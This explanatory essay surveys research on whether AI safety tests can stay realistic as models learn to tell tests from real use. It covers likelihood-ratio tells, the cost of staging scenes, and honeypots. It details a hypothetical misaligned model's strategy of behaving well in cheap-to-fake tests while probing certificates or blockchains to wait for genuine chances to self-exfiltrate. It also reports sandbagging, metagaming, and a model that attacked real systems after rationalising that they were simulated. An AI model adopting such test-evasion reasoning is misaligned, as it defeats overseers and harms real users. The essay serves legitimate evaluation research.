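# Can evaluators keep AI safety tests realistic as models grow more capable?

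## What a realistic test is for

AI developers and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models before release. Some tests measure skills, such as finding security flaws in software or answering expert questions in biology. Others look for behavior that a model might hide when someone is watching, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging the work they give it. Testers cannot simply wait for such behavior to appear with real customers, so they stage a situation that should look like ordinary use, often with a planted opportunity to misbehave (a honeypot), and see what the model does.

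A model that recognises a test can behave well in it and differently elsewhere, and models have become good at recognising them. Some argue that testers can't prevent this, because they have to get every detail of a scene right and a single mistake can reveal the test. Others reply that real use is full of oddities too, so an odd detail doesn't prove that a scene is a test. Another reply is that a model may behave well simply because it can never be sure whether it is being tested.

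*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scenario. The model under test works as a coding assistant inside an AI company and receives research tasks, some of which would alter the model itself. A second AI system, the auditor agent, plays the human colleagues and makes up the output of the tools that the model calls. The researchers ran four models from 2025 through such scenarios and found no sabotage. Since the research is imaginary, the finding matters for what it implies about how the same model would behave in the same job at a real company.

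### From the test to real use

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) points out that every kind of evaluation depends on that implication. It cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars carried software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode while it lasted. The instruments read correctly, but the cars still polluted on the road. In another of the paper's examples, nobody programmed the evasion. Researchers evolving digital organisms tried to eliminate fast replicators by checking replication rates during particular episodes. The resulting organisms replicated fast in every episode except those.

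Their example of an imaginary coding assistant shows how much evidence is lost when a model can recognise tests. The developer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be misaligned or aligned, in which case it never plants a security flaw on purpose. The developer runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it catches no planted flaw. If a misaligned assistant would plant a flaw in 1% of tasks, whether or not it was being tested, it would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, or roughly 0.00004. A clean record would then lower the probability of misalignment from 50% to below 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant recognises every test and plants no flaws during testing, it is certain to pass, just as an aligned one is. The probability of misalignment then stays at 50% after 1,000 clean results, and another 1,000 tests of the same kind would not change it.

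Tests of capability are much less affected when a model recognises that it is being tested. A model that writes a working exploit in an obvious test can write exploits. Kovařík and colleagues note that a recognised test therefore still sets a lower bound on capability, but not an upper bound, since the model may underperform on purpose (researchers call this sandbagging). *Instrumental Choices* (2026) distinguishes what models can do from what they tend to choose. For tendencies, the lower bound is nearly worthless, because good conduct in a recognised test shows only that the model is able to behave well, which was already clear. The tools for measuring tendencies are also cruder. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises most indicators for simply averaging some bias over many answers, whereas formal models of ability have long compared a system's skill with the difficulty of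 the task.

### The adversary that testers assume

Much of the debate about realism concerns a hypothetical "strategic misaligned model", which has goals its makers would reject but behaves well until it judges that acting on them is safe. *If this were a test, how much would it cost* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, assumes that this model is competent enough to do serious harm, makes plans, and knows roughly how its makers train, test and deploy it. The model need not "really" have goals or beliefs, as long as it acts as if it does. The essay asks whether testing before release would catch such a model if one existed, and does not argue that one is likely.

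No one has shown that any current model fits this description. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it reported recklessness and biased reasoning, but found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. This gives some reassurance, but less than it would for most hypotheses, because ordinary tests would miss a model of this kind. Souly and colleagues give a similar caution about their own clean result, noting that a model might sabotage research only where it was highly confident of getting away with it. The hypothesis is useful as a stress test of the method. Tests that would miss such a model can still catch careless or accidental misbehaviour, which is most of what testers have found so far.

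### Recognising a test and recognising real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test as a test. Deployment awareness is its ability to recognise real use as real use, confidently enough to act on it. Real use, or deployment, means work for actual users or inside a company, where the model's actions have consequences. A model can have both abilities, only the first, only the second, or neither.

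| | The model recognises the situation | The model is mistaken or unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | Evaluation awareness. A strategic misaligned model can behave well for the occasion and pass. | If the model takes the scene for real, the evaluator sees what it would do in earnest. |
| **Real use** | Deployment awareness. A strategic misaligned model can act on its goals without fear of a staged trap. | A strategic misaligned model holds back, which protects its users. A model that thinks nothing in a simulation matters may do real damage. |

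A model that mistakes a test for real use helps the evaluator, but the effect of the opposite mistake depends on what the model does with the belief. Believing it was in a test would restrain a model that was scheming cautiously, but in Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 used that belief as an excuse. The model had been given a hacking exercise and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. It uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model wrote throughout that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic does not treat this as an honest error, because the model had plenty of evidence to the contrary and explained it away.

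A misaligned model needs to recognize tests more reliably than it needs to recognize deployment. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* (2026), a companion essay on LessWrong, considers a model that misbehaves unless it notices a test. The first test it fails to notice exposes it, so its evaluation awareness would have to be close to perfect. A model that behaves well unless it is sure it is deployed could do harm even if it is sure in only 1% of high-stakes real cases.

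The essay also explains the difference using probability. Evaluation awareness comes from observing something that would hardly ever occur in real use, and deployment awareness from observing something that would hardly ever occur in a test. Any feature that is more common in one setting than in the other is a tell. An evaluator who removes every artificial feature from a test has dealt with the first kind of tell, but may have done nothing about real situations that no test could imitate.

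A commenter on the essay objected that even this pair of terms is too coarse. A scheming model would care whether it could get away with a particular action. Evidence that it cannot identify deployment might therefore be falsely reassuring if it can identify, for example, a gap in the monitoring. The essay largely concedes that the relevant questions are whether an action could backfire and how far it would advance the model's goals. Companies monitor some real use closely, and some tests affect real people. "Test" and "real use" are shorthand for high and low risk of getting caught, and they are worth keeping mainly because nearly all the measurements use them.

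### Telling, wondering and acting

A model may be able to tell tests from real use but never consider whether it is being tested unless someone raises the question. It may also consider the question and behave the same way. Researchers separately measure whether a model can tell the difference, whether it considers the question unprompted, and whether doing so changes its behavior, and the results do not always agree.

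In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test or from real use. This measures only the model's ability to tell the two apart. They treat the score as an upper limit on how well the model recognizes tests without being asked, because a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice on its own. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet checked.

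Evidence about how often models wonder whether they are being tested comes mostly from verbalised awareness, where a model says in its written reasoning or output that it may be in a test. Souly and colleagues compared a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 with the slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5. With written reasoning switched on, the newer model mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and the older one in 36.3%. But when asked directly, the newer model was slightly better at telling the researchers' sabotage scenarios from real sessions, so ranking the models' ability to recognise tests by how often they mentioned them would have put the two in the wrong order.

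Suspicion does not always spoil a test. Souly and colleagues distinguish flaws in the staging from task-driven awareness, which is suspicion that arises from what the model has to do or what tempts it. If the same tasks occur in real use, they should raise the same suspicion there, and the test may still be a fair sample. A model can also be suspicious without forming a view about whether it is being tested. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) describe metagaming, which is reasoning about grading, reward or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. A model that follows an instruction only because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether or not it has decided if it is in a test or in real use. They also found metagaming in real use, in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding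 agent inside the company.

A model can judge that an action would be harmful and still take it. In July 2026, during a test by the UK institute, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its own work, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the person was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16, it still attacked in every run that resumed the task. The researchers simulated the internet for these reruns, so they did not directly observe real use, but the result shows that a model's answers about its situation are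 a poor guide to how it will act.

### The first sightings

In March 2024 Anthropic was testing whether Claude 3 Opus could find one sentence about pizza toppings in a long collection of documents on programming and startups. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*, the model found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Alex Albert, an engineer at the company, called for more realistic evaluations in a post that VentureBeat reproduced in *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it* (2024). The first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests came a year later, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* by Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025). They gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, half from tests and half from real use, and had nine models classify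 them. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic sessions, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that people did better, scoring 0.996 on agentic sessions and 0.81 on plain chat, where the best model scored 0.77. It adds that the models too often labelled real sessions as tests. Newer models have since replaced those nine, and Li and colleagues have measured scores of up to 0.89 on a newer collection.

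### What would count as winning

An evaluator could win this contest in three senses, and success in one does not bring the others with it.

The most demanding goal is indistinguishability, where the model cannot tell the test from real use. Kovařík and colleagues work out what this would achieve with the coding assistant. A misaligned assistant that cannot tell the two apart has to plant flaws at the same rate in both. If it gains only from flaws in real use, and not from honest work, its best rate with 1,000 tests is about 1 in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it passes it plants about ten flaws in 10,000 real tasks. So even perfect staging gives only a good chance of detection and a low rate of harm, and guarantees neither. A test can also convince the model but portray the wrong job. *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, another LessWrong essay, describes a hypothetical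 model that builds a company's security system alone in a test, believes the situation is real and does well, and then behaves badly once the company puts it to work in a team.

Evaluators could instead aim only for tests that predict how a model will behave in real use. A test can do this even if the model recognises it, as long as the model behaves as it would have anyway. But this is hard to confirm before release, when there is no behaviour in real use to compare with. A good result from a model that recognised the test could mean either that the model is well behaved or that it is gaming the test.

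Realistic tests can also succeed in a different way, by deterring harm, which doesn't require the evaluator to learn anything. If a strategic misaligned model can never rule out that an opportunity is a honeypot, it may let real ones pass as well. This makes its users safer without changing its goals. But the model has to remain unsure in the real situations where it could do the most harm, and this uncertainty won't restrain a model that takes being in a simulation as permission to misbehave.

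A single slip in the staging makes a test distinguishable from real use. The slip makes the test worse at predicting how the model will behave in real use only if the model acts on what it noticed. It weakens deterrence only if similar slips don't occur in real use.

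## Why one inconsistency may be enough

The argument that testers must lose comes mainly from *If this were a test, how much would it cost*, by Vojtěch Kovařík and Tomáš Gavenčiak, two researchers in Prague. They compare a staged test to a work of fiction. Each detail a writer adds can clash with any of the others, so the number of possible clashes grows faster than the number of details. The writer has to keep track of everything, while a reader needs to spot only one plot hole. A tester may be worse off than a novelist, because the model reading the scene may be smarter than the tester.

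The essay's two versions differ on how much the model has to find. In the version on the project's website, the evaluator must get every relevant detail right and the model "only needs to find one inconsistency". *The Argument*, a summary of the project's position on the same site, gives three examples: a date that doesn't match the news, a reply from an online service that doesn't fit the code, and a price that contradicts the market. In the LessWrong version, the evaluator must keep every detail consistent with all the others and with everything the model already knows, while the model has to accumulate "a handful of oddities that are jointly implausible" or that otherwise suggest a test.

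The second version is easier to defend. One wrong date proves little, since real files contain wrong dates too, but several oddities that would hardly ever occur together in real work are stronger evidence of a test. The revision is incomplete, though, because the LessWrong text still says, when discussing planting deliberate mistakes in real use, that the model needs to find only one type of discrepancy that nobody thought to plant.

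### How quickly slips become likely

Suppose a scene contains n details that the model could check, and each is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. All of them are right with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one flaw is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Even a tester who gets 99% of details right has about a 95% chance of making at least one error in a test with 300 details (1 − 0.99^300). To bring that chance down to 5%, the tester would have to lower the error rate to about 0.017%, or one error in roughly 5,850 details.

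This formula treats each detail as right or wrong on its own, whereas a plot hole is a clash between details. Three hundred details form 44,850 pairs. If every pair were equally and independently likely to clash, the probability for each pair would have to be about one in 870,000 to keep the chance of at least one clash at 5%. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because most pairs are unrelated (an invoice number can't contradict the weather) and details copied from real life already agree. *Entanglement between an AI and its environment*, another essay in the series, makes the more cautious claim that the cost of a test grows at least in proportion to the amount of invented information, and probably faster.

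Nobody has proved that building a consistent scene is harder than catching an inconsistent one. *Open Problems*, also on the project's site, calls this claim the "load-bearing conjecture" of the whole argument. The intuition is that checking one suspected contradiction is quick, while writing a scene without any requires making every detail fit with all the others. Kovařík and Gavenčiak have not turned this intuition into a theorem. They lack a good measure of how much a task depends on its surroundings, and they haven't settled whether "indistinguishable" should mean after one question or after a long interaction.

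There is also a known way the conjecture could fail. Someone who wants a puzzle with a solution can choose the solution first and build the puzzle around it. This is easy, and some kinds of puzzle made this way are indistinguishable from random ones. If the same is true of realistic scenes, testers could mass-produce them. *The Argument* accepts that its central claim would be wrong if someone built a generator that fooled the best AI detectors across realistic tasks at a reasonable cost.

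The same arithmetic can help evaluators catch a model that misbehaves unless it spots a flaw. If each test has a 5% chance of being flawless, 100 independent tests have a more than 99% chance of including at least one flawless test. But the tests may not be independent. If one staging tool leaves the same flaw in all of them, running 100 is no more likely to expose the model than running one. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure it is in real use would pass whether or not the tests are independent.

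### How much a flaw gives away

A flaw helps the model only to the extent that it is more common in tests than in real use. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds of a test after the observations = odds before × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₖ

Each LR is a likelihood ratio, the probability of that observation in a test divided by its probability in real use. Multiplying the ratios is correct if the observations are independent within tests and within real use. Otherwise, each ratio must be conditioned on the earlier observations.

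Suppose a model believes that 1 in 100 sessions of a certain kind is a test. It then finds a reference to a file that doesn't exist. If this happens in 10% of tests and 5% of real sessions, it is twice as likely in a test, and the probability that the session is a test rises from 1% to about 2%. Suppose the model instead finds the name of a testing tool in an error message, which happens in 10% of tests but only one in 100,000 real sessions. This is 10,000 times as likely in a test, so the probability rises from 1% to about 99%. The two flaws are equally common in tests, and the second is decisive only because it almost never occurs in real use.

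Several weaker clues can together have the same effect as one strong clue. Five unrelated oddities, each four times as common in tests as in real use, have a combined ratio of 1,024 and would raise the model's estimate of the probability that it is being tested from 1% to about 91%. These numbers illustrate the LessWrong version of the argument. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers models that adjust their behaviour to any signal correlated with evaluation, even one that doesn't uniquely identify a test. Such a model could bias the results while still thinking that the scene is probably real.

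Details that check out are evidence of real use, and they can outweigh a flaw. If the error rate in the scene with 300 details is 1% in tests and 0.5% in real use, and the model checks everything and finds k flaws, the combined likelihood ratio in favor of a test is (0.01/0.005)^k × (0.99/0.995)^(300 − k). For one flaw this is about 0.44, so finding exactly one makes real use more likely, because a test would usually have contained more. Three flaws, the average for a test, give a ratio of only 1.8, and six give about 15. With these error rates, the claim that one inconsistency is enough is badly wrong. The claim about a handful of oddities still holds, but most tests would not contain enough of them.

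A cautious misaligned model benefits more from a scene without flaws than from a scene with one. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a strategy that it credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, in which a model misbehaves only on inputs that could not appear in a test. Careless testing makes such inputs easier to identify. If 1% of the details in tests are wrong and real sessions contain no errors, a model that starts at even odds can be 95% confident that it is in real use after finding 300 correct details, and 99.99% confident after about 920. Real sessions do contain errors, so few of them would offer such a long run of correct details.

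### What the argument takes for granted

The argument that one inconsistency is enough assumes that flaws arise independently and that the model detects them, has learned what real use looks like, and can check any detail. Each assumption is doubtful for current tests and models.

Flaws often have a common cause. Suppose the 300 details come from ten sources, thirty from each, and each source has a 1% chance of spoiling all thirty of its details. Any given detail is still wrong 1% of the time, but the chance that the scene contains a flaw falls from 95% to just under 10%. Common causes also let testers remove many flaws at once. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an auditor agent real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. When a judge compared one of the agent's tests with a real session, it then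 mistook the test for the real one 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Improving a single detail achieves less. According to *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a tool that made the first user message more realistic did not make whole transcripts more realistic.

A single cause that testers fail to remove can affect a whole scene. Li and colleagues found that how test-like a real session seems depends partly on which model wrote the AI's side of it, even after another model rewrote up to the last nine messages. A model looking for oddities might see dozens of clues in one model's writing style, but because they share a cause, they would amount to roughly one piece of evidence. A model that treated them as independent would become far too confident.

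A flaw also has no effect if the model overlooks it. If the model notices each flaw with probability d, the chance that it notices at least one is 1 − (1 − pd)^n. With 300 details, an error rate of 1% and d at 10%, that chance is 26%, compared with 95% if the model noticed every flaw. The value of d depends on what the model is doing. For a planned experiment on faking the internet, *Open Problems* distinguishes between a model busy with an unrelated task, a model asked afterwards whether the scene was real, and a model searching for inconsistencies, with hand-written checks as a further level. Most published measurements come from asking the model afterwards, so at best they give an upper limit on d.

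The value of d also doesn't seem to reflect a single skill. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six measures of evaluation awareness across 37 open models and found that only 1 of the 15 correlations between them was significant. For example, a model's success at classifying transcripts was unrelated to the signal researchers could read from its internal activity. Some models recognise a test by its multiple-choice format or because they remember the benchmark, and neither requires them to find a contradiction. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely more on context, which is closer to finding a contradiction. Even when a model suspects a test, the suspicion may not last. Souly and colleagues saw models mention that they might be in a test, carry on with the task, and later reason confidently as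 if the situation were real.

A model has to know how often an oddity occurs in real use to apply Bayes' rule, and current models appear to have a poor idea of this. When Li and colleagues asked six models to judge real coding sessions, the models called them tests about half the time, whether a model from their own family or another had written the AI's side. The wording of the question may have encouraged suspicion, but it also changed the answers in ways it would not change a well-informed judge's. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work as tests when asked about the motive behind an interaction, but more than 89% when asked where the same transcripts came from.

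Souly and colleagues showed models a real coding session next to a staged one and asked them to pick out the staged one. When the staged session had an ordinary task, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. All of them did better when the staged session offered an opportunity for sabotage, mainly because the stakes seemed unusually high. More realistic dates and prices would not remove this task-driven awareness.

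Kovařík and Gavenčiak have a partial answer to this objection. A reader can see that two details contradict each other without knowing the rest of the story, so the model may not need a full picture of real use. They also argue that inconsistencies matter more in information that is critical to the task. Someone who wants holiday tips can be vague about their budget without arousing suspicion, but someone who wants a correct tax return has a strong reason to supply the right invoices. Some contradictions therefore deserve a high likelihood ratio, though they aren't conclusive, because real people do sometimes supply contradictory invoices.

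The last assumption, that the model can check details at will, depends partly on the evaluator, who decides what the model can open and query. A commenter on the LessWrong version also pointed out that a model may give itself away by checking more than its task requires. One author agreed but replied that on difficult tasks the model would come across the evidence just by doing the work. If so, watching for unnecessary checks protects simple tests better than the complicated ones where a misaligned model could do the most harm.

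Evaluators can also undo mistakes. Another commenter suggested generating the scene as the model goes along and rewinding whenever the model notices a contradiction. The auditor agent that Souly and colleagues used already does something like this, often going back to an earlier point when the model refuses or mentions being tested. Even if only 5% of attempts are flawless, a tester who can start again after every noticed flaw needs only about 20 attempts on average, and going back a few steps should take less work than starting again.

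But rewinding works only when the evaluator can tell that the model has noticed something. An auditor that keeps rewinding until the model stops mentioning tests may end up with a run in which the model is suspicious but doesn't say so. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but expect the effect to be small for current models, since their auditor did not push hard for such runs. The essay's author also replied to the commenter that a capable model in a complex scene would keep finding flaws. Some of these would contradict events from much earlier, so the evaluator would often have to rewind a long way. At some point, it would take less work to build that part of the scene properly.

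## What it costs to fake an important situation

Kovařík and Gavenčiak's second argument applies even when a model finds no flaws in a scene. The model can still ask what the scene would have cost to stage, which is the question in the title of *If this were a test, how much would it cost*. If the answer is more than any likely tester would pay, the model can conclude that the situation is real. Correcting errors in the scene doesn't prevent the model from reaching deployment awareness this way. To fool a model that reasons like this, a tester has to spend more than the model expects or find a cheaper way to build the scene than the model knows about.

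### Waiting for the real opportunity

The essay describes a strategy for a misaligned model. By default, the model does what its developers want, and does it well, so that nobody has a reason to suspect it. Meanwhile, it looks for chances to advance its own goals, for example by gaining influence or copying itself to computers outside its developers' control. It takes such a chance only if it has strong evidence that it is genuine.

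The model can judge whether a situation is a test by how much it would cost to stage. It compares that cost with what the result would be worth to whoever might be testing it. It behaves well whenever the situation looks affordable to stage, so it passes every test that testers can afford.

Kovařík and Gavenčiak expect a capable misaligned AI to find a plan that works at least as well as this one, though not necessarily the same plan. They report that current models already bring up most of these ideas when asked how they would act if misaligned. One model mentioned checking for "web completeness", presumably meaning whether the internet it could reach had gaps.

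### Cheap and expensive situations

Suppose a user tells the model that he has gained control of a country's nuclear arsenal, and asks whether he should threaten everybody until they make the model ruler of the world. Typing this takes about a minute, and so many people could have typed it as a test that a strategic model wouldn't find saying yes worth the risk, even if this user were serious. Running a known benchmark such as MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that checks for unethical behaviour, costs perhaps a few hundred dollars, because somebody else has already built it. A strategic model would be just as wary of a neatly framed moral dilemma, or of great power offered without explanation.

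At the other extreme, suppose the model has unrestricted internet access and is using it to spy on a foreign country. It picks its own targets and can inspect anything it finds at random, so a few superficial fakes won't be enough. The documents, passwords and cryptographic keys it steals must all be consistent with one another. It can also send spam or probe strangers' systems, which a real intelligence service would allow but an ordinary tester could not, so the tester would have to invent the consequences.

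Testers could avoid some of this expense by leaving the model connected to the real internet, but that is dangerous. After Mythos 5 attacked a real person's software project during a test, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that it is essential to build test environments where models can't cause harm even if they try. A careful tester therefore has to fake the internet, so a model that can confirm its connection is real has some evidence that it isn't being tested by a careful tester.

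The essay's other example of a situation that is hard to fake is research on the next generation of AI. Inside an AI company, a model may see years of research data, the weights of unreleased models and the staff's messages to each other. Inventing all this consistently would take an outsider an immense amount of work, and even more if the model can run experiments and talk to colleagues. The model can use the same reasoning to work out who might be testing it. If it sees a large, consistent body of Google DeepMind's internal data, then either the situation is real or Google DeepMind has approved the test. The model can also rule out some kinds of oversight, since someone could read and alter its emails at leisure but would have to tamper with a live voice call in real time.

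The essay gives no formula, but a simple bound captures the reasoning. Suppose testers spend a total of B on staging one kind of opportunity, each test costs c, and R real opportunities of that kind arise. The testers can afford at most B/c tests, so

odds that a given opportunity is a test ≤ B / (c × R)

Suppose evaluators have a budget of $10 million and the model will have one real opportunity. If each test costs $1,000, tests could outnumber the real opportunity by 10,000 to 1. If a test costs $1 billion, the evaluators can't afford even one, and the model's only reason to doubt that the situation is real is that it may have misjudged the budget or the price. Kovařík and Gavenčiak point out that if a model roughly calculates a 99.99% probability of real use, its remaining doubt is no protection.

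A model could misapply the bound by counting the full cost of building an environment against a single test. Most of the cost of an elaborate environment lies in building it, and testers can use it many times. One that costs $9 million to build and $1,000 per test to run yields 1,000 tests for $10 million, or $10,000 each. The same is true in the benchmark example, where a benchmark is cheap to run only because its builders have already paid for it. However, the builders of an expensive environment would have to keep it out of training data, or models would recognise it.

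### Why a false date needs a false world

Real data satisfy many constraints at once. Accounts have to balance, sales follow the seasons, and prices in one market limit prices in another, so a tester who changes one fact has to change everything that depends on it.

Kovařík and Gavenčiak's main example is the date. Suppose the model has free access to the internet, and the tester wants it to believe that it is summer when it is December. A filter could replace every date on every page, but online shops would still be advertising Christmas products. Another AI could rewrite the shops' pages too, but it would have to keep thousands of websites consistent with each other. Some sites also publish cryptographically signed and timestamped records, which a tester can't forge. Faking a war would be harder still, because wars affect share prices, flight routes and the calendar of public events. This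 would make it very difficult to test a model that planned to seize power only when a war made some government desperate for its help.

A poor fake of an important situation can also spoil a test of a well-meaning model. *Deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* compares this to asking a leading geopolitical analyst for advice on an invented crisis with inconsistent trade figures and outdated policies. The analyst might be unable to give a meaningful answer, since no coherent situation matches the description. An AI with the same expertise would have to guess what the tester meant, and its behaviour would depend on the guess.

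Signed records only partly protect the model from being fooled. A signature prevents a tester from inventing a record but not from replaying an old one, so a tester with a good archive can fake a past date but not a future one. A fresh exchange is harder to fake. The companion essay suggests that the model could write a message to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and check that the message appears there.

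All such checks depend on the model seeing their true results, and in many tests it doesn't. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges in which another AI made up the output of every tool. In one excerpt from its reasoning, Mythos 5 examines the certificate that identifies GitHub, a code-sharing site, and concludes that it is connected to the real site because a test environment could not possibly have a genuine certificate and its key. The simulator had only written text describing a valid certificate, which took almost no effort. In another excerpt, Mythos 5 concludes instead that something is fabricating the whole site, including the certificate.

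Seven of the eight models stated more often that the online services were real than that they were simulated. The exception was GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and each of the others in less than 10%. So most current models can still mistake a simulation that is easy to build for one that is hard to build. According to a footnote in the companion essay, the waiting strategy fails if the model is overconfident about which signals are hard to fake. A scheming model that trusted the certificate as Mythos 5 did could expose itself in a test that is very easy to build. A more capable one might do the signature check's arithmetic in its own reasoning, where the simulator can't interfere.

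Mythos 5 also made the opposite mistake in the July incident, when it took real people for simulated ones. When the researchers later asked it whether the project's maintainer was real, it often argued that a file of instructions for AI coding assistants showed the maintainer was an AI, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the models' answers. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the attack to continue. They suspect that a drive to finish the task biased the reasoning. A misaligned model whose goals depended on an opportunity being real might instead be biased towards concluding that it was real, which would make the model easier to catch.

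### The conjecture about high stakes

Kovařík and Gavenčiak's key conjecture is that powerful AI will often be able to recognise real use by estimating what a situation would cost to fake, particularly where the stakes are highest. They reason that developers build powerful AI to use it. AI companies will have it speed up their own research, and businesses and armies will give it access to their records. Important work requires a lot of real information, which is expensive to fake. The model can work this out before its release, so it can wait for real use. They conclude that testing before release, by itself, gives no assurance about what such a model would do with a real opportunity to seize power.

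They have no formal proof of this conjecture either, partly because they lack the same measure of how much a task depends on its surroundings. The conjecture also has exceptions. A deep problem in pure mathematics may fit on one page, and testing a model on it requires no staging, although solving it seems unlikely to give the model much chance to seize power.

A test costs more as the stakes rise, but its results are also worth more. A company has far more reason to find out whether a model would sabotage the company's next AI system than whether the model gives bad holiday tips, so it should be willing to pay more for the sabotage test. The conjecture holds only where the cost outgrows what a company would pay, and nobody has measured either. Kovařík and Gavenčiak give figures for their cheap examples but describe the expensive ones only in words such as "immense".

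### Tests run years later

A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a model may misjudge the date of its test. If its training text ends in 2026, it may estimate that the year is 2026 when it is really 2032 and testers have much better tools. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. If the cost of staging a scene also fell 9-fold a year, a $10 million test would cost about $1,500 four years later. That assumption is generous, because cheaper AI does not make private data or live access to the world cheaper at the same rate.

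One author agreed that developers should run such tests but doubted that they would deter a misaligned model. The model might see an apparent chance to take over in 2028 that nobody in 2028 could afford to stage. Either the chance is real, or the year is actually 2032 and the chance is a test. If the model's policy is to act, it takes over in the real 2028, and the 2032 tests never happen. The author added that this argument assumes such a chance is likely to arise.

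The reply also assumes that the takeover succeeds. After a failed attempt, or a smaller harm such as a planted security flaw, there would still be testers in 2032. And the reply works better for an old model that testers bring back than for the commenter's example of a new model that a developer trains on old text in 2032. That model did not exist in 2026, so its willingness to act could not have prevented the test. Few developers would want to release a model that lacked six years of knowledge, but they could use one to test whether their training methods produce models that wait for an opportunity.

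### Scenes made on demand

The spying example is expensive partly because the fake has to contain everything the model might look at. A tester who generates the scene as the model goes along only has to create what the model actually looks at, and can rewind whenever the model notices a contradiction. The paper answers that so much rewinding would cost more than building the scene properly, but this is again a conjecture.

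One of them added that testers mostly don't work this way, and that models recognize this. That is no longer quite right, since Souly and colleagues already test this way with Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more realistic such scenes become with extra compute. The auditor agent drafts four versions of each action. A copy of the model under test criticises each draft, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The researchers then showed a judge each test beside a real session and recorded how often the judge mistook the test for the real one. They call this the realism win rate, and 50% would mean that the judge can't tell the two apart. The method raised the rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet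 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

The researchers also tried spending a similar amount on rewinding. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and try other branches. On a subset of the scenarios, the most realistic branch reached 18% for Sonnet 4.6, against 28% for the method with criticism. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, rewinding made no clear difference. The branches were several times longer than ordinary tests, which may have made them easier to recognise, and the auditor was not rewinding specifically to remove contradictions. Still, the result favours the researchers' view that building a scenario carefully works better than making repeated attempts.

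Spending money on realism can also weaken the test, because an easy way to make a scenario more believable is to tone down the temptation it was meant to contain. In the scenarios for GPT-5.5, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the test kept to its intended purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

### The developer's discount

The effort needed to stage a realistic test depends heavily on who runs it. An academic who wants to know whether a model would sabotage AI research has to invent a company, while an AI company that already uses models in its research can test them with real data and tasks. Academics have the same advantage when they test models on their own work. For example, someone who already asks models for help with grant proposals can test with little extra effort whether they give sabotaged advice. Kovařík and Gavenčiak regard tests that draw on the tester's real work as the most promising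 countermeasure.

This weakens one of their main examples, research on the next generation of AI. They expect a model to conclude that such research would take too many resources to fake, but the company doing it also has the most reason to test for sabotage. Consistent internal data lets the model rule out every outside tester, but not its own developer. OpenAI, which has real conversations to replay, found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that three measures of evaluation awareness stayed within 2.6 times their level in real use. Outsiders can get part of this advantage. Souly and colleagues worked out how Anthropic's coding tool operates by inspecting the requests it sends, and then imitated it, though they still had to invent the company's research.

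Even an insider has to isolate the test from the real world so that bad actions do no harm. Someone who reuses a real grant proposal will probably do so after the deadline, and then has to hide the date, the confirmation email and the funder's status page from the model. For a complex project, this clean-up could take as much work as staging the situation from scratch.

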